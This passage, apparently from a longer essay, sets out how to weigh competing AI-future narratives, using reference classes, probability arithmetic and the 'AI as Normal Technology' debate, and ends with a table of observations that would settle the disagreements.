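Each reference class has a flaw. The class of all futurist predictions includes predictions of cities on the ocean floor, which have little to do with software. The class of general-purpose technologies contains only successes. The AI forecasts cover only five years, and a few improvements in language models settled many of them at once.

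A critical reply to the sceptics, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), rejects the comparison with electricity, arguing that earlier tools helped people to think, whereas AI does the thinking. It also objects that if failed predictions of radical change always counted against the next one, nothing could ever be bigger than what came before. But a record of failure should lower a probability without reducing it to zero. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before calculating the odds. If fifty narratives have promised a new economic order and none has delivered it, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2 per cent.

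Major inventions such as the laser, penicillin and the transatlantic telegraph, studied by the research group AI Impacts, are a reference class more favourable to believers in an AI transition. The first versions were nearly useless, but improvement was often rapid afterwards. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but every six months in the fifteen years after the first laser. Experts often disagreed about what would work until somebody made it work, so disagreement among AI researchers is weak evidence that a breakthrough is far away. The writer gave about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of these patterns was mostly wrong, and accepted a reader's objection that the sample favoured sudden inventions over gradual ones like the computer.

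The narrative contains several kinds of claim, so no single reference class fits all of it. It seems better to compare each claim with past claims of the same kind, such as claims about test scores with earlier claims about test scores, and claims about the future of parliaments with Toffler's forecasts about parliaments.

### The arithmetic of believing a story

Suppose that ten of a hundred narratives like the one in question are true, and that good writing makes 80 per cent of the true ones and 80 per cent of the false ones persuasive. Eight true narratives and 72 false ones will then be persuasive, so a persuasive narrative still has a 10 per cent chance of being true. Its persuasiveness is no evidence of its truth, because it would be equally convincing if it were false. The experiments on vivid detail and confident advisers suggest that persuasiveness often gives readers almost no evidence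 of truth.

Evidence makes a narrative more likely to be true when it turns up more often for true narratives than for false ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 narratives are true, and an outside measurement supports half of the true ones but only a tenth of the false ones. Five true narratives and nine false ones then have that support, so a narrative with it has a 5 in 14 chance of being true, or about 36 per cent, up from 10 per cent. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would raise the chance to about 74 per cent. If both pieces came from the same measurement, the chance would stay at 36 per cent.

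A poor record affects the starting figure of 10 per cent. A sceptic who has already lowered that figure because earlier narratives failed would count the record twice by also dismissing the new measurement because believers always have measurements. The dismissal is fair only if false narratives usually had equally good support. Some had numbers, such as the hundred-day claim about internet traffic, but that claim failed an outside check.

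Narratives also combine claims. If a story has five independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Often the steps are not independent. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, rests its reply to the sceptics on one event, AI improving itself in a loop, which it expects within two to ten years. If that happened, many later steps would become more likely. If the first step has a 70 per cent chance and each later step has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 46 per cent.

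An outcome may also come about in more than one way. If two independent chains of events each have a 17 per cent chance of leading to the same transformation, the chance that at least one does is about 31 per cent, but the story the author told still has only a 17 per cent chance of coming true.

This arithmetic is easy to abuse. A critic can divide almost any claim into twenty steps, give each a generous-looking probability of 90 per cent, and multiply them to get 12 per cent for the whole claim.

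### Five claims inside one narrative

Together, the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues and the story in *AI 2027* show that a single narrative can make claims about what AI will be able to do and when, how fast people will adopt it, who will gain, and who will govern.

The evidence is strongest on capability, where forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's scores since 2021. The main doubt concerns work that is hard to mark. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected their papers. These are first results, and they plan to repeat the test with better models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, shares part of this doubt. In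 *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

The date is less secure. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI will do better than the best human researchers, and got answers from February 2027 to mid-2028. The close agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on the same recent speed-up or on a company's reports about itself, which the forecasters admit may be too optimistic. They also could not say with confidence why their model of three months earlier had been so wrong. The record is a good reason to take dates within a few years seriously, but it gives much less support to any particular year.

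So far, the evidence on diffusion favours slower change than the narrative assumes. Meta had money, engineers and its own models, but it abandoned a plan to reorganise around AI agents that included cutting some teams by 60 per cent, according to an Ars Technica report cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). One company's failure doesn't show that other companies will fail.

There is little evidence on how the gains from AI will be distributed. The same page cites a Stanford study that found a 19 per cent fall in entry-level employment in fields affected by AI. Even if AI caused all of it, the figure covers only young people in some occupations and doesn't show who will own the gains in 2035. Economists still disagree about how workers fared between 1800 and 1840, even after two centuries.

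Claims about political order have the least support. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, which he conceded. They add that election manipulation by AI has not reached the scale many people feared, while few foresaw how many people would use AI companions. A reader can therefore believe much of what a narrative claims about the technology without accepting its claims about political order.

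### The sceptics' narrative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists, set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect large economic and social effects, but over decades, because there are limits to how fast people can invent methods, turn them into products and change how they work. People would stay in control, and a growing share of their jobs would be supervising AI. The essay describes what they think is the median outcome and gives no probabilities.

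Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with transformationalists less than the labels suggest. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they think AI could eventually automate most cognitive work, much as machines took over most physical work. On that view, AI is transformative in the sense that the industrial revolution was, so Fisher and Severini's question about whether it will transform society does not separate the camps. They differ mainly over timing and diffusion.

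By 2026 the emphasis had shifted. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and say they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. On medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials would delay new drugs however quickly AI discovered them, and ask how regulators could speed up trials.

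The same five-part test applies to them. On capability, the 2025 essay made a checkable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this is already proving false. It concedes that the best human forecasters were still about 20 per cent ahead, but cites a projection that AI will draw level by mid-2027. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the professionals also beat every individual bot. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind within a year and now thinks the machines are close to the best people, though he works with a company that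 builds them. The prediction has held so far, but the gap between AI and the best human forecasters is narrowing.

Their other checkable claim was that AI would not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counters with an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment does not test the claim.

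The sceptics also make long-range forecasts of the kind that has a poor record. Narayanan and Kapoor, according to Asterisk, expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next fifty years. That is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can usefully look beyond the next phase of AI. They also claim that people and institutions will stay in control, which is a claim about political order with no better evidence than there is for competing claims.

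Sceptics of rapid AI change have their strongest argument in diffusion. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan points out that forecasters expect radiologists' employment to grow for decades, apparently not because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI. If so, AI can pass every test of a job's skills and still not replace the people who do it. The opposing argument is that a bottleneck holds only until some firm finds a way round it. Suppose five independent routes to rapid change each have a 20 per cent chance of opening. The chance that all five stay closed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so a story without rapid change also depends on several claims all being true.

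Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes protect their view from refutation. In their guide, they say that the core of the thesis is a picture of how technology affects society, whatever the particular effects, and that many readers find it almost tautological. Toffler protected his view in a similar way in his introduction. Elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapoor accept a clear test. They say the normal-technology view will have failed if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and cheaper, arrives and goes into use within a decade.

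### Erdil's later dates

The position of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, fits neither label. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he debates Kokotajlo and gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He puts the chance of a rapid, software-driven explosion in AI's abilities within about three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep speeding up its own development for long with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data.

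Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than it sounds. Evidence five times as likely if Kokotajlo is right than if Erdil is would raise a 20 per cent chance that Kokotajlo is right to about 56 per cent, so one surprising measurement could bring their views together. Both already think that society needs a plan. Citing Erdil as a sceptic can also mislead, because full automation by 2040 would be faster than most of the transitions that Toffler and Schwab described.

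### Questions for any narrative, and what to watch

A reader can put the same questions to Kokotajlo, Narayanan or the next author:

1. Which claims are about what machines can do, and which are about what people will do?
2. After what date would the author admit to being wrong?
3. What does the author expect to see next year that an informed opponent does not?
4. Who measured the evidence, and what would a different result have cost them?
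5. Which past cases has the author left out of the comparison?
6. If one step fails, how much of the story is left?

The question about next year rules out some popular evidence. In 2025 both camps agreed in Asterisk that AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. New records on those tests are therefore about as likely whichever camp is right, and should not change anyone's mind. The camps can also be wrong where they agree. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently by early 2029. AI's recent proofs make that look wrong, although a defender could say that people chose the problems.

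The following observations would separate the positions better.

| By the end of | Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | An AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the world's best human ones | Lifland and colleagues; if it fails to happen, Erdil gains |
| 2027 | AI can beat any game on the Steam store, and robots fold laundry at about human speed | Erdil expects both; if they fail, progress is slower than even he thinks |
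| 2028 | Expert reviewers regularly accept open-ended research by AI agents working alone | Transformationalists, on capability |
| 2028 | Bots beat professional forecasters by a clear margin in several seasons | Transformationalists, on capability |
| 2028 | Young workers in exposed jobs keep losing ground after general hiring recovers | Warnings about distribution |
| 2028 | The world economy grows by more than 5 per cent a year for two years, with no slump to recover from | Transformationalists, on diffusion; about 3 per cent favours the normal-technology view |

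The table has no row for political order because the most likely events would fit both stories. A strict new law on AI, for example, could mean that institutions are in control or that governments think they are losing control.

One missed date should rarely settle whether to believe an AI narrative. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Suppose a reader trusts him and a sceptic who gives 2 per cent equally. If no such AI exists by the end of November 2027, the reader's trust in Christiano should fall only from 50 to about 40 per cent, because he also thought that outcome more likely than not. Several missed dates in a row would count for much more.

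The forecasts by Christiano and by Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which is reasonable because the forecasters are urging companies to slow down. But they would need to say in advance how long a pause must be before the forecast no longer applies, because a six-week delay could not excuse a three-year miss.
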